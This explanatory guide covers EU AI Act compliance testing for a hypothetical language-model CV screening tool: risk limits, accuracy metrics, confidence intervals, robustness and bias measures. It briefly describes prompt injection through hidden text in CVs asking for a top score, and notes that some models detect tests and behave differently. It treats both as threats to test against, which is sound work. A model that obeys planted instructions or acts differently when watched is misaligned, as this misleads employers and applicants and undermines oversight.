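The tool is equally accurate in the last two rows, but the number of people harmed differs by a factor of sixteen. The provider can measure the error rate in its own tests, but the other two figures depend on the employer's staff. It is also easy to overestimate how well reviewers catch errors.

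Small changes matter most when the provider assumes that recruiters are very careful. If recruiters catch 80% of errors instead of 90%, they miss twice as many. Until the provider has evidence from real use, it should calculate with cautious values. With the values in the last row, a limit of five wrongful rejections would require an error rate of about 1.6 in 1,000, less than a third of the rate allowed earlier.

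The number of people harmed also depends on how widely the tool is sold. If fifty employers of the same size used it, the 30 wrongful rejections would become 1,500 at the same error rate. The risk file should therefore give the expected number of people harmed as well as the error rate.

### Does an average suit an individual right?

Thirty wrongful rejections among 20,000 applicants is an average risk of 0.15%. But if 2,000 of the applicants had foreign qualifications and received 20 of the 30 wrongful rejections, their risk would be 1%, compared with 0.06% for everyone else. They would be 18 times as likely as other applicants to lose an interview because of the tool. A provider therefore needs limits for particular groups as well as an overall limit.

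Averages also let one person's gain cancel out another's loss. Suppose the tool prevented 50 wrongful rejections that tired recruiters would otherwise have made. Fewer people would lose out overall, which is a good reason to use the tool. But each of the 30 could still object that they lost an interview because of a false statement, and the fact that someone else got an interview doesn't answer that objection.

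This objection has a limit, because every selection method produces errors, and a ban on all errors would rule out human recruiters too. If errors are random, every applicant faces the same small risk, and the provider can reasonably limit the average error rate and offer a way to correct mistakes. But if errors depend on sex or origin, some applicants face a higher risk for a reason that equality law is meant to exclude.

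The company's own bias limit requires women's shortlisting rate to be at least 0.90 times men's, but a ratio can hide a large difference in the number of people shortlisted. With 10,000 equally qualified applicants of each sex, the tool could shortlist 3,000 men and 2,700 women and still pass. That difference of 300 women is ten times the number of people wrongly rejected in the first calculation.

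Passing the test also wouldn't prove that the employer had treated any particular woman lawfully. Laux and colleagues explain that courts decide what equality means case by case and seldom set general thresholds. The limit is a condition for releasing the software, and discrimination below it is still not permitted.

Some risk methods do not rely purely on averaging. *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), which the European Data Protection Supervisor wrote for EU institutions, includes a grid of likelihood and severity that rates the most severe harms as a very high risk even when they are unlikely. The guidance concerns data protection law, and it also leaves each organisation to decide what risk it will accept. But a provider under the AI Act could likewise set some limits by severity alone.

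### Who should decide what is acceptable?

Several scholars object to leaving this decision to the provider. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) observes that the Act relies mainly on developers to judge acceptable risk and gives the people affected no defined role. Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that commercial providers have an interest in resolving doubts in the way that costs them least.

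Critics also doubt that standards bodies should decide. Fraser and Bello y Villarino say these bodies consist largely of technology industry insiders with little experience of human rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) questions their expertise and legitimacy. Even an advisory group to ISO, the international standards organisation, once concluded that ISO had no authority to set social obligations and that this was a matter for governments.

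Standards bodies tend not to say how much bias or error is acceptable. When Laux and colleagues examined ISO's documents on AI, they found methods for measuring bias but no limits on it. They expected the European standards to be similar, and so far the draft of prEN 18228 is. They worry that a provider could choose a convenient limit, follow the standard and then benefit from the presumption of conformity, under which following a cited standard counts as meeting the Act's requirements.

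The main reply is that a statute cannot contain limits for every context. A 3% error rate has different consequences in CV summaries than in X-ray reports. Even for one recruitment tool, the harm depends on how recruiters use it. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission accordingly asks for standards that require providers to select, declare and validate their own accuracy measures and levels. Laux and colleagues themselves accept much of this argument, since they doubt that any general standard could settle what counts as an equal outcome in a particular case.

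The reply is a convincing argument against putting a number in the Act, but it does not show that the provider alone should choose the number. Laux and colleagues propose "ethical disclosure by default", under which standards would require a minimum set of tests and public reports. Employers, affected people, regulators and courts could then use the results to decide what is acceptable locally.

That would make weak limits easier to challenge. But an employer that buys a tool to save time is hardly neutral, and few applicants could interpret a test report. Article 9 also requires thresholds to be set before release, when most of these people have not yet seen the system.

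Fraser and Bello y Villarino propose addressing the problem earlier by having affected groups contribute to judgements about acceptable risk, with guidance from regulators. For recruitment tools, regulators could publish worked examples of acceptable limits without fixing one number for every product. The software company could show its calculation to workers' representatives and equality bodies before settling on a limit of five wrongful rejections a year, and record their objections beside its reasons.

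## How are accuracy, consistency and robustness shown?

A limit on errors is of little use unless the provider can show that the system stays within it. Article 15 of the AI Act governs much of that evidence. The figures below for the recruitment tool are invented.

### What Article 15 requires

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 15* sets the general duty to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects". Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

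For robustness, paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those arising from its contact with people or other systems. For instance, applicants upload photographs of paper CVs, and an employer's software may cut off the end of a long file. The provider must guard against such faults with technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks, under cybersecurity.

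*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies several terms that providers will struggle to apply. One is robustness, which the Act does not define. The paper infers from Article 15(4) and (5) that robustness covers accidental causes of failure, while cybersecurity covers intentional ones. It is a robustness problem if a CV's two-column layout confuses the recruitment tool, and a cybersecurity problem if an applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the tool to award a high score. The two categories overlap somewhat, because the EU's Cybersecurity Act, whose certificates can count towards compliance with Article 15, also covers accidents.

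The required level of robustness is also unclear, since "appropriate" in paragraph 1 sounds weaker than "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4. Nolte and colleagues treat the first as a general principle and the second as its application to robustness, so the stricter wording applies. They then soften it in light of the system's purpose, the state of the art and the Act's acceptance of some residual risk. This again raises the unsettled question of how much cost matters under Article 9. The required level can also rise as the state of the art advances. If a cheap and reliable way to read photographed CVs appears next year, a tool that still garbles them may no longer comply.

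The Act doesn't explain "consistently" either. One possible measure is the variance of a metric over time, meaning how far it strays from its average. By that measure, a tool with a 3% error rate every month is consistent, even if it gives the same applicant 64 points in the morning and 75 in the afternoon. A provider should therefore also measure how much the tool's scores vary for the same applicant.

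Another difficulty is that the Act regulates whole systems, whereas most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider must assess each component and then combine the results. In the recruitment tool, one program extracts the text from the applicant's file before the language model reads it. If that program jumbles a two-column CV, even a faithful summary of the extracted text will be wrong. Testers should therefore give the system original files rather than clean text.

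### What the standards are likely to add

In its request for standards, the European Commission defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. It warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", usually the share of correct answers, which is only one possible metric. The request binds the standards bodies, not providers, but it is a further reason for the software company to report on summaries as well as scores. The request also allows the standards to include metrics for particular kinds of system where justified.

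The standards on accuracy and robustness are still some way from completion. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described a draft, prEN 18229-2, that covered both subjects and was about to go to the Commission for review. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed Part 2 as a standard on transparency and showed no part on accuracy or robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a German project page, lists the two subjects separately, as Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness, both with a start date of 4 August 2026.

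A provider that relies on older guidance or orders the draft by its title could end up with a document on the wrong subject. In its December guide on robustness, AESIA (2025) described prEN 18229-2 as the future foundation for assessing accuracy and robustness, and DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, above a summary about transparency.

According to its public summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 will provide terminology, requirements and guidance on accuracy for organisations in any sector. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticised the earlier plans for this kind of breadth. It argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where people use it. "The tool is robust" is therefore an incomplete claim. A tester can check a more specific one, such as "photographing a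 CV changes the score by no more than 3 points".

A separate international draft, ISO/IEC 23282, deals more specifically with language. According to the contents list in DIN's *Evaluationsmethoden für die Genauigkeit von Systemen zur Verarbeitung natürlicher Sprache* (2026), it covers automated metrics, human assessment, types of error, automatic summaries, systems with several components, and requirements for test data. The draft is not final, and the Finnish comment period ran until 4 November 2026, according to SFS's *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026).

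### Choosing a measure

The share of correct decisions is the obvious measure of accuracy for a score, but it can mislead badly. Suppose 1,000 people apply and a panel of recruiters judges 100 of them suitable. A tool that rejected everyone would be 90% accurate, because it would be right about the 900 unsuitable applicants. If the recruitment tool instead shortlists 100 people, of whom 80 are suitable, it is right about those 80 and about the 880 unsuitable people it rejected. That makes it 96% accurate, even though it missed one in five suitable applicants.

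The company should therefore report two other figures. Recall is the share of suitable applicants that the tool shortlists, and precision is the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable. Both are 80% here. Recall matters more to applicants and precision to a recruiter who wants to save time, so publishing only one would favour one side.

The panel can make mistakes. If two experienced recruiters agree with each other on only 85% of CVs, a tool that agrees with one of them 85% of the time may be about as good as a second recruiter. Reporting the recruiters' agreement rate alongside the tool's would help.

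A summary needs a different kind of measure. The draft of ISO/IEC 23282 lists several automated metrics, including ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written reference text. If the reference is "She holds a bachelor's degree in engineering", a summary that reads "She holds a master's degree in engineering" shares six of its seven words and scores highly, even though it gets her degree wrong. Word overlap can show that a summary covers the right topics, but the company needs people or a more exact method to count false statements.

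The company also has to choose whether to count errors by statement or by summary. If each summary contains 15 statements and one statement in 500 is false, the company can truthfully report that 99.8% of statements are correct, even though about 3% of summaries contain an error. The summary figure is more useful to the employer, because a recruiter reads a whole summary about one person.

The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a set of engineering notes, likewise treats accuracy under the Act as a set of quality measures chosen to suit the problem. That freedom is reasonable, but it lets a provider try ten metrics and declare only the one with the best result. Choosing the metrics before the test prevents this, and Article 9 already requires it.

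### Keeping the test data honest

Test CVs have to be separate from those the developers used to build the tool. This is easy to get wrong with a language model, because developers can fit the tool to the test CVs without training the model. For example, an engineer might read twenty faulty summaries, add a line to the model's instructions to prevent such faults, and run the same test again. The result would improve partly because the instructions had been fitted to those CVs. The company should keep a set of test CVs that the developers never see, and replace it once its contents have influenced a change.

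The test set must also resemble the applications the tool will receive. If an employer gets mostly two-page CVs from graduates, a test on senior engineers' CVs with eight pages of projects is weak evidence of how well the tool will perform for that employer.

Testers sometimes include extra CVs of a rare kind so that they can measure them properly. They must then correct the overall error rate. Suppose 90% of an employer's CVs are in English and 10% in German, but the test set has 500 of each. If 1% of the English summaries and 5% of the German ones are faulty, the raw error rate is 3%. Weighted by the employer's actual mix of CVs, the expected rate is 1.4%. The report should also give the rate for each language, because an applicant who writes in German faces the 5% rate.

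### What a sample can prove

Suppose the company has also set a limit of 4% for summaries with any fault, including small ones such as a wrong month. Reviewers check 400 summaries and find faults in 12, or 3.0%, which appears to meet the limit.

But another 400 summaries might have contained 8 faulty ones, or 17. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true error rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small percentages. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

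(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 12 in 400, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. The true rate could well be above 4%, so the company has not shown that the tool meets its limit, but it has not shown that the tool fails either. Since only the upper end matters for a limit, the company could have used a one-sided 95% bound, but that is 4.7%, which is still above 4%.

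With a sample of 400 summaries, the tool passes under the two-sided interval only if at most 8 are faulty. If its true error rate is about 3%, the company needs a sample of roughly 1,500, and should plan for more in case the next sample has a slightly higher error rate. If two reviewers each spend six minutes on every summary, 1,500 summaries take 300 hours of reviewer time. This workload is a good reason to decide early how much precision a limit needs.

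The company must also fix the sample size before testing starts. A tool with a true error rate of exactly 4% would pass the 400-summary test about one time in fifty. It would pass much more often if the testers kept adding summaries and stopped as soon as the result looked good enough.

When a test finds no errors, the rule of three puts the true error rate, with 95% confidence, at no more than about 3 divided by the number of trials. If 300 summaries contain no invented degree, the rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 clean summaries is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. To support a limit of 5 in 1,000, the company would need 600 clean summaries.

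These calculations assume that the summaries are independent. Running 40 CVs ten times each also produces 400 summaries, but they cover far less variety than summaries of 400 different CVs would. The calculations also apply separately to each subgroup about which the company wants to make a claim. If only 40 of the CVs come from nurses and none of their summaries is faulty, the true fault rate for nurses could still be about 7%. Small subgroups also limit comparisons between women and men or between ethnic groups.

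### Does the same CV get the same answer?

A language model normally selects each next piece of text partly at random from the likely options. Developers can turn this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always selects the most likely piece, but its output can still vary.

The cause is rounding. Computers store decimals with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit. In standard arithmetic on most computers, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A supplier's servers usually process many customers' requests together, and the number in each group, which depends on how busy the service is, can change the order of the sums. This usually makes no difference to the output, but if two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny change can switch which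 one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. The supplier may also move the model to other hardware or update it under the same name.

The simplest test is to run the same CV several times. Suppose the company takes 200 CVs, runs each ten times and applies the employer's cut-off. For 176 of them the decision is the same in all ten runs, and for 24 it changes at least once. The company can report that 88% of CVs got a stable decision. If each of the 24 split eight to two, it could also report that any two runs agree on about 96% of CVs. Both figures are correct. The 88% is more revealing, but it depends on the number of runs and would probably fall with twenty.

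Unstable decisions tend to cluster near the cut-off. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and the cut-off is 70, an applicant who averages 71 passes about 63% of the time. The company could run each CV three times and use the middle score, which costs more, or instruct recruiters to treat scores near the cut-off as a tie. Storing the first result and returning it on every later request would produce perfect agreement but hide the variation, so testers should switch off any such storage.

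Two further tests change the CV but not the facts about the applicant. In the first, testers reword it, for example from "managed a team of six" to "led six people". In the second, they reorder it, perhaps by placing education before work experience. They then count how often the decision changes and compare this with the baseline from the identical-input test. If rewording changes 9% of decisions and reordering changes 5%, while two runs of an untouched CV differ in about 4% of cases, wording clearly deserves attention, but the apparent effect of order may be due to chance.

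To check whether summaries are consistent, the testers should compare the jobs, dates and qualifications they report rather than their wording, because two summaries can state the same facts in different sentences. Consistency does not establish accuracy, since a tool could give an applicant the same invented master's degree in all ten runs.

### What happens when the input changes?

Robustness tests use inputs that are faulty, unusual or different from those used in development. Some changes to the input should change the output, so the company must write down the response it expects for each change.

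| Change | Test | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Misspell some ordinary words in each CV | Same decision and same facts |
| Another language | Use professional translations of the same CVs | Same decision and facts, or a notice that the tool does not support the language |
| Odd format | Submit the same CV in two columns, as a table and as a photograph | Same facts, or the file comes back unscored |
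| Missing field | Delete a graduation year or the end date of a job | Summary reports the gap and does not fill it |
| Shifted population | Use CVs from a profession or country absent from development | Error rate stays within the limit |
| Planted instruction | Hide a sentence in the CV that asks for a top score | Score does not rise, and the recruiter gets a warning |

AESIA gives a worked procedure for the first kind of change, using a system that separates true complaints from false ones. Testers select equal numbers of true and false complaints, randomly replace 5% of the words in each with others from a general Spanish vocabulary, and check whether the classifications stay the same. The concern is that a single keyword could make the system classify a true complaint as false, and nobody would then deal with it properly.

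The method works for CVs only if testers leave words such as "nurse" or "bachelor's" unchanged and replace only the rest. Replacing those words at random would alter the applicant's qualifications, so a change in score would be justified. AESIA also points out that this type of test is local, so it supports conclusions only about the inputs tested and close variations of them. Starting with more CVs, of more kinds, widens the range of inputs those conclusions cover.

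Nolte and colleagues explain that the usual measure of robustness in machine learning is the gap between accuracy on normal inputs and accuracy on changed ones. They warn that a system may look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. Suppose 12 of 400 summaries are faulty when applicants upload text files, and 28 when the testers photograph the same CVs. The company could report that accuracy fell from 97% to 93%, which sounds mild, or that the error rate more than doubled, from 3% to 7%. The declaration should give both error rates.

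With a result like that, the company can improve the text extraction or make the tool decline photographed CVs and pass them to a recruiter. AESIA recommends the second approach in principle, saying that a system should be able to stop in a controlled way where the provider cannot guarantee robustness. This only helps if someone reads the CVs the tool declines. Otherwise applicants without a computer, who are more likely to send photographs, drop out of the selection.

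Shifted populations are harder to handle, because the company cannot test on applicants it has not thought of. It can approximate the problem by leaving a whole profession out of development and testing the tool on it afterwards. Using the tool can also shift the population. If word spreads that it favours certain phrases, applicants will add them, and the phrases will lose any value they had as evidence. Article 15(4)'s rule on feedback loops covers only systems that keep learning after release. However, Nolte and colleagues note that such loops can also reduce the accuracy of a fixed model, so the general duty in paragraph 1 may still apply.

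The law treats planted instructions as a cybersecurity matter, but the company can test for them in the same session. Testers prepare pairs of CVs that are identical except for hidden text, such as white letters on a white background, and compare the scores. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three. The result gives no assurance about new kinds of attack because, unlike typing errors, attacks can be adapted to get around whatever the company blocks. The company should therefore add new attacks to the test whenever it learns of them.

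### Do public benchmarks count as evidence?

Suppliers of language models advertise their results on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Being able to cite these results in its technical documentation would save the software company much effort.

Their first weakness is contamination. Published questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce those answers. The company often can't rule this out because it has no access to the training data. Its own tests have the same problem if they use sample CVs from public websites.

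Benchmarks also tend to cover narrow tasks. A model may answer university-level physics questions very well and still merge two jobs in a CV into one. Even a benchmark on summarising news articles would be a weak substitute for testing on CVs, because a news summary can leave out most names and dates, but a CV summary can't. A benchmark result also describes the model under the supplier's settings, whereas Article 15 applies to the whole tool, including text extraction and the software company's instructions.

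Some language models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. An artificial CV for "Jane Doe", with round dates and an obviously planted error, may reveal the test. The company can reduce this risk by using realistic CVs and the same instructions, file types and servers as in normal operation. It can then compare the error rate in testing with the rate in a sample of summaries from actual use. A clear difference would suggest that the test was unrepresentative, whether or not the model detected it.

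Better common methods may emerge, and the Commission is expected to encourage them under Article 15(2). Simmons & Simmons' *AI View 30 April 2026* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI through benchmarks and simulated attacks. For now, a public benchmark helps narrow down which language models to try, but it should carry little weight as evidence of compliance unless its task, languages and conditions closely match the product's and its questions have stayed private.

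### A sample accuracy declaration

Suppose the company improves the tool and then tests it on a new sample of 1,600 summaries, a size it fixed in advance. Reviewers find 44 faulty. The upper end of the interval is now 3.7%, so the tool meets the 4% limit. The accuracy declaration in the tool's instructions could look like this. All figures are invented, and the brackets show 95% Wilson intervals.

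| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Version | Recruitment tool 3.2, with the language model and instructions named in the release notes |
| Use covered | Scoring and summarising applications for office jobs, from CVs in English or German submitted as text files |
| Summary test | 1,600 CVs from six employers, none used in development, in the employers' usual mix of languages |
| Summaries with any fault | 44 of 1,600, or 2.8% (2.1% to 3.7%) |
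| Summaries with an invented qualification | 2 of 1,600, or 0.13% (0.03% to 0.45%) |
| Summaries that omit a qualification the job requires | 8 of 1,600, or 0.5% (0.25% to 0.98%) |
| Score | In a test with 1,000 applicants, the tool shortlisted 80 of the 100 whom a panel judged suitable, or 80% (71% to 87%), and 20 others |
| Repeat runs | Same decision in ten runs for 176 of 200 CVs, or 88% (83% to 92%). Treat scores within 6 points of the cut-off as a tie |
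| Photographed CVs | 28 of 400 summaries faulty in testing, or 7.0% (4.9% to 9.9%). The tool now returns photographs unscored, and a recruiter must read them |
| Planted instructions | No effect on the score in 300 attempts. New forms of attack may succeed |
| Results by group | Separate table, with error rates by language, sex and age |
| Not tested | Other languages, creative portfolios and applications for medical jobs |
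| Check for the employer | Compare 100 summaries with the CVs. If eight or more are faulty, contact the provider |

Article 15(3) requires only the levels and metrics, so the intervals and the final row go beyond its wording. The employer can use the check to test whether the declared rate holds for its own applicants. If the true error rate were 2.8%, a sample of 100 summaries would contain eight or more faulty ones less than 1% of the time.

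The row on scores may affect the employer's decisions most. An employer that knows the tool misses one suitable applicant in five can lower the cut-off or have a recruiter read a sample of the rejected CVs.

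## How is bias detected?

The accuracy declaration for the recruitment tool refers to a separate table of results by group. To fill it in, the software company must decide which groups to compare, what to measure and how large a difference matters. The AI Act specifies little of this. All the tool's figures below are invented.

### What Article 10 requires

Paragraph 2(f) of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be examined for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs. This would happen if the employer's shortlists, which the tool had shaped, became next year's examples of good applicants. Paragraph 2(g) requires action on any bias found.

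Paragraph 3 requires the data to be representative and to have "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups on whom people will use the system. Under paragraph 4, the data must also take into account the setting in which the system will be used. A set of American CVs, for example, would be a poor test of a hiring system used in Leipzig.

Under paragraph 6, if development involves no training, the requirements apply only to the test data. The software company could argue that this applies to it, since it only writes instructions for a model that another firm trained. That argument is open to doubt because the tool depends on a trained model. Either way, the requirements cover the company's test CVs.

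The article does not specify a measure of bias. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) criticises this gap and warns that, without clearer guidance, AI systems may perpetuate existing biases.

### Examining the data

For the practical steps, a provider can turn to ISO/IEC's technical report TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021). The European standards bodies adopted it unchanged as CEN/CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023). Following it gives no presumption of conformity because it is still a technical report.

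The examination can start by checking which groups are underrepresented in the data. Suppose 12% of the employer's applicants are over 55, but only 3% of the people in the test set are. The company should add CVs from older applicants and also find out why so few were included. Perhaps its engineers discarded CVs without a graduation year, which older applicants often leave out. Those applicants would then be missing from the test set as well as the rest of the data. ISO/IEC warn that deleting incomplete records, or filling the gaps with estimates, can create a bias that tests of the model would not normally detect.

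The labels in the company's test need a different check, because the panel that marks applicants as qualified or unqualified may share the prejudices of past recruiters. The company could give the same 200 women's CVs to two panels and show the names to only one. If the panel that sees the names marks 64 of the women as qualified and the other marks 76, the names may be affecting the labels. Hiding the names wouldn't correct a fault in the instructions, though. A panel told to value unbroken employment will still mark down parents who took leave.

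The last step is to look for proxies, which are fields that stand in for a protected trait. In CV screening, according to ISO/IEC, a salutation or occupation can reveal gender, and a university can indicate race. ISO/IEC also describe an algorithm that favours years of continuous service and so disadvantages carers who return to work. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) points out that the European Commission included "proxy discrimination" in its 2023 request for standards.

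The company can look for proxies by removing names and photographs from CVs and having a separate program predict each applicant's sex from the rest. If the program is right 80% of the time on a set with equal numbers of women and men, the CVs still contain plenty of cues, but the recruitment tool may not use them. *Beyond the Name* (2026), which studied ethnic cues in de-identified CVs written for Australian jobs, makes the same reservation about its own results. To find out, the company must also change the suspect field and check whether the tool's score changes.

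Some proxies are relevant to the job. Years of experience correlate with age, for example, but an employer may need an experienced engineer. For each such field, the company should record why the job requires it and whether something less closely tied to the protected trait would do. The *Algorithmic bias risk management methodology* (2025) from Estonia's equality commissioner comes with a spreadsheet workbook in which the company could record this analysis.

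### What the European standard may add

CEN-CENELEC is drafting a standard on bias, prEN 18283, to support Article 10. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, the standard will cover bias in data and bias from choices in algorithm design.

A June 2025 outline in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) gives some idea of the contents. In it, the working group's convenor listed clauses on examples of bias and on its management, assessment and reduction. The entry for measures of bias was marked "help welcomed". The clauses on reduction dealt with raw data and its annotations, which the software company cannot change in a model it licenses.

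Progress on the draft has been slow. ETUC reported in February 2026 that it was due at the Commission by 15 June, before any public enquiry. Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) dates the draft November 2026, which may only be the planned date.

The standard's published scope includes bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their own specification of the system, in the context of the AI Act. If the software company's specification rewards continuous service, it is unclear whether the resulting disadvantage to carers counts as unwanted. The reference to the Act should bring it within the standard, because Article 10 covers unlawful discrimination whatever the provider intended. The company would be wise to assume that the standard covers it.

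Until the standard appears, providers can follow the sequence in TR 24027. Before testing, the provider chooses the relevant groups, selects and justifies its measures, and sets the largest difference it will allow between groups. It then calculates the results for each group.

### Four measures and an example

Suppose the company tests an early version of the tool on 1,000 men and 500 women. The panel considers 400 of the men and 160 of the women qualified. The tool shortlists 300 men, 240 of them qualified, and 120 women, 96 of them qualified.

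| Measure | Formula | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Shortlisted ÷ all applicants | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% | 120 ÷ 500 = 24% |
| True positive rate | Qualified and shortlisted ÷ all qualified | 240 ÷ 400 = 60% | 96 ÷ 160 = 60% |
| False positive rate | Unqualified but shortlisted ÷ all unqualified | 60 ÷ 600 = 10% | 24 ÷ 340 = 7.1% |
| Predictive value | Qualified and shortlisted ÷ all shortlisted | 240 ÷ 300 = 80% | 96 ÷ 120 = 80% |

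The selection-rate ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, which here is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.80. The true positive rate and the predictive value are the recall and precision from the previous section, calculated for each group.

This tool appears biased against women when measured by the selection-rate ratio. However, qualified women and men have the same 60% chance of being shortlisted, and shortlisted women are as likely to be qualified as shortlisted men. Unqualified men, though, are more likely than unqualified women to get an interview.

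The company's traceability table sets a limit of 0.90 for applicants with equivalent qualifications. If "qualified" is a fair stand-in for equivalent qualifications, the ratio is 60 ÷ 60, or 1.00, and the tool passes. It would fail if the same limit applied to the raw selection rates, so the result depends on the choice of measure.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The disagreement arises because the base rate *p*, the share of each group that is qualified, is 40% for the men and 32% for the women. *TPR* stands for the true positive rate, *FPR* for the false positive rate and *PPV* for the predictive value.

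In a group of *N* applicants, the tool shortlists *TPR* × *p* × *N* qualified people and *FPR* × (1 − *p*) × *N* unqualified ones. The predictive value is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so *N* cancels out:

*PPV* = (*TPR* × *p*) ÷ (*TPR* × *p* + *FPR* × (1 − *p*))

Solving this for the false positive rate gives:

*FPR* = *TPR* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*) ÷ *PPV*

The false positive rate is 0.60 × (0.40 ÷ 0.60) × (0.20 ÷ 0.80), or 10%, for the men and 0.60 × (0.32 ÷ 0.68) × (0.20 ÷ 0.80), or 7.1%, for the women. The two calculations differ only in *p*, the base rate. If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same predictive value but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool shortlists no unqualified applicants or no qualified ones.

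Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relationship in a study of risk scores for criminal defendants. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues independently proved a similar theorem for scores, with exceptions only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. A group's selection rate equals *p* × *TPR* ÷ *PPV*, so when two groups have the same *TPR* and *PPV*, the ratio of their selection rates equals the ratio of their base rates, 0.32 ÷ 0.40.

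The company could equalize the selection rates by shortlisting 150 women instead of 120, but another measure would change. If 80% of the 150 were qualified, the tool would shortlist 120 of the 160 qualified women, or 75%, compared with 60% of the qualified men. If the shortlist still included only 96 qualified women, the predictive value for women would fall to 64%.

ISO/IEC use an invented lender to show the danger of relying on one measure. The lender requires equal selection rates, and its system passes because it approves 70% of immigrants and 70% of other applicants. But it approves only 81% of the creditworthy immigrants, compared with 93% of the other creditworthy applicants. ISO/IEC warn that the lender could be accused of discrimination.

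For a recruitment tool, the true positive rate is a sensible main measure, because the harm that matters most to applicants is being rejected when they are qualified. But it depends heavily on the labels. Suppose the panel wrongly marked 40 qualified women as unqualified, and the tool shortlisted only 4 of them. The tool would then have shortlisted 100 of 200 qualified women, a true positive rate of 50%, and the apparent equality with men would have come from the panel's mistake. The company should therefore report all four measures and investigate a gap in any of them.

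*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out that if a product has several suppliers and each optimises its component for a different measure of fairness, the combined system may meet no coherent standard. It recommends that suppliers disclose which definition of fairness they used. The software company should ask the firm that licenses out the language model which definition it used, and still run its own tests on the finished tool.

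### Changing only the name

Group measures show a difference but not its cause. The women in the example may have had different careers from the men, or the tool may have reacted to their sex. A paired test distinguishes between these explanations. Testers make two versions of a CV that are identical except for one cue, usually the name, and run both through the tool.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) describes a test that makes 4 to 10 versions of each CV by inserting a single line at the top with a name or a region. The researchers first removed contact details and statements of gender, age and citizenship, and replaced pronouns referring to the candidate with "they". Otherwise, a CV with the name "James" could contain a reference that calls the candidate "she", which would distort the comparison.

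*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) signalled race and gender through names and also through an award or a role in an organisation at the end of the CV. A European provider needs cues that signal group membership among its own applicants. Most published tests use typically Black and White American names, so they provide little evidence of how a tool treats applicants with Turkish names in Germany or Roma applicants in Slovakia.

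Suppose the company runs each of 1,000 CVs through the tool twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The tool shortlists both versions of 280 CVs and rejects both versions of 670. For 32 CVs it shortlists only the version with the man's name, and for 18 only the version with the woman's. The selection rates are 31.2% for men's names and 29.8% for women's, a ratio of about 0.96.

The 950 pairs with matching decisions reveal nothing about the direction of any bias. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, therefore uses only the two mismatched counts, *b* and *c*:

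(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

For 32 and 18, the result is 13² ÷ 50, or 3.4. It would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the tilt towards men may be due to chance. A larger test could settle this. In the earlier consistency test, two runs of an unchanged CV gave different decisions about 4% of the time, so around 40 of the 50 mismatches would probably have occurred without any change of name.

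*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), reviewing earlier audits, notes that the wording and format of instructions affect a language model's output, and that models comparing candidates may favour whichever comes first. In one audit it cites, ties and order preferences were as large as the demographic effects under study. Testers should therefore randomise the order of candidates and repeat the test with several wordings.

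### What hiring experiments have found

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report one of the largest paired tests so far. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 American advertisements for entry-level jobs. The profiles in a pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. Fourteen language models each judged 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

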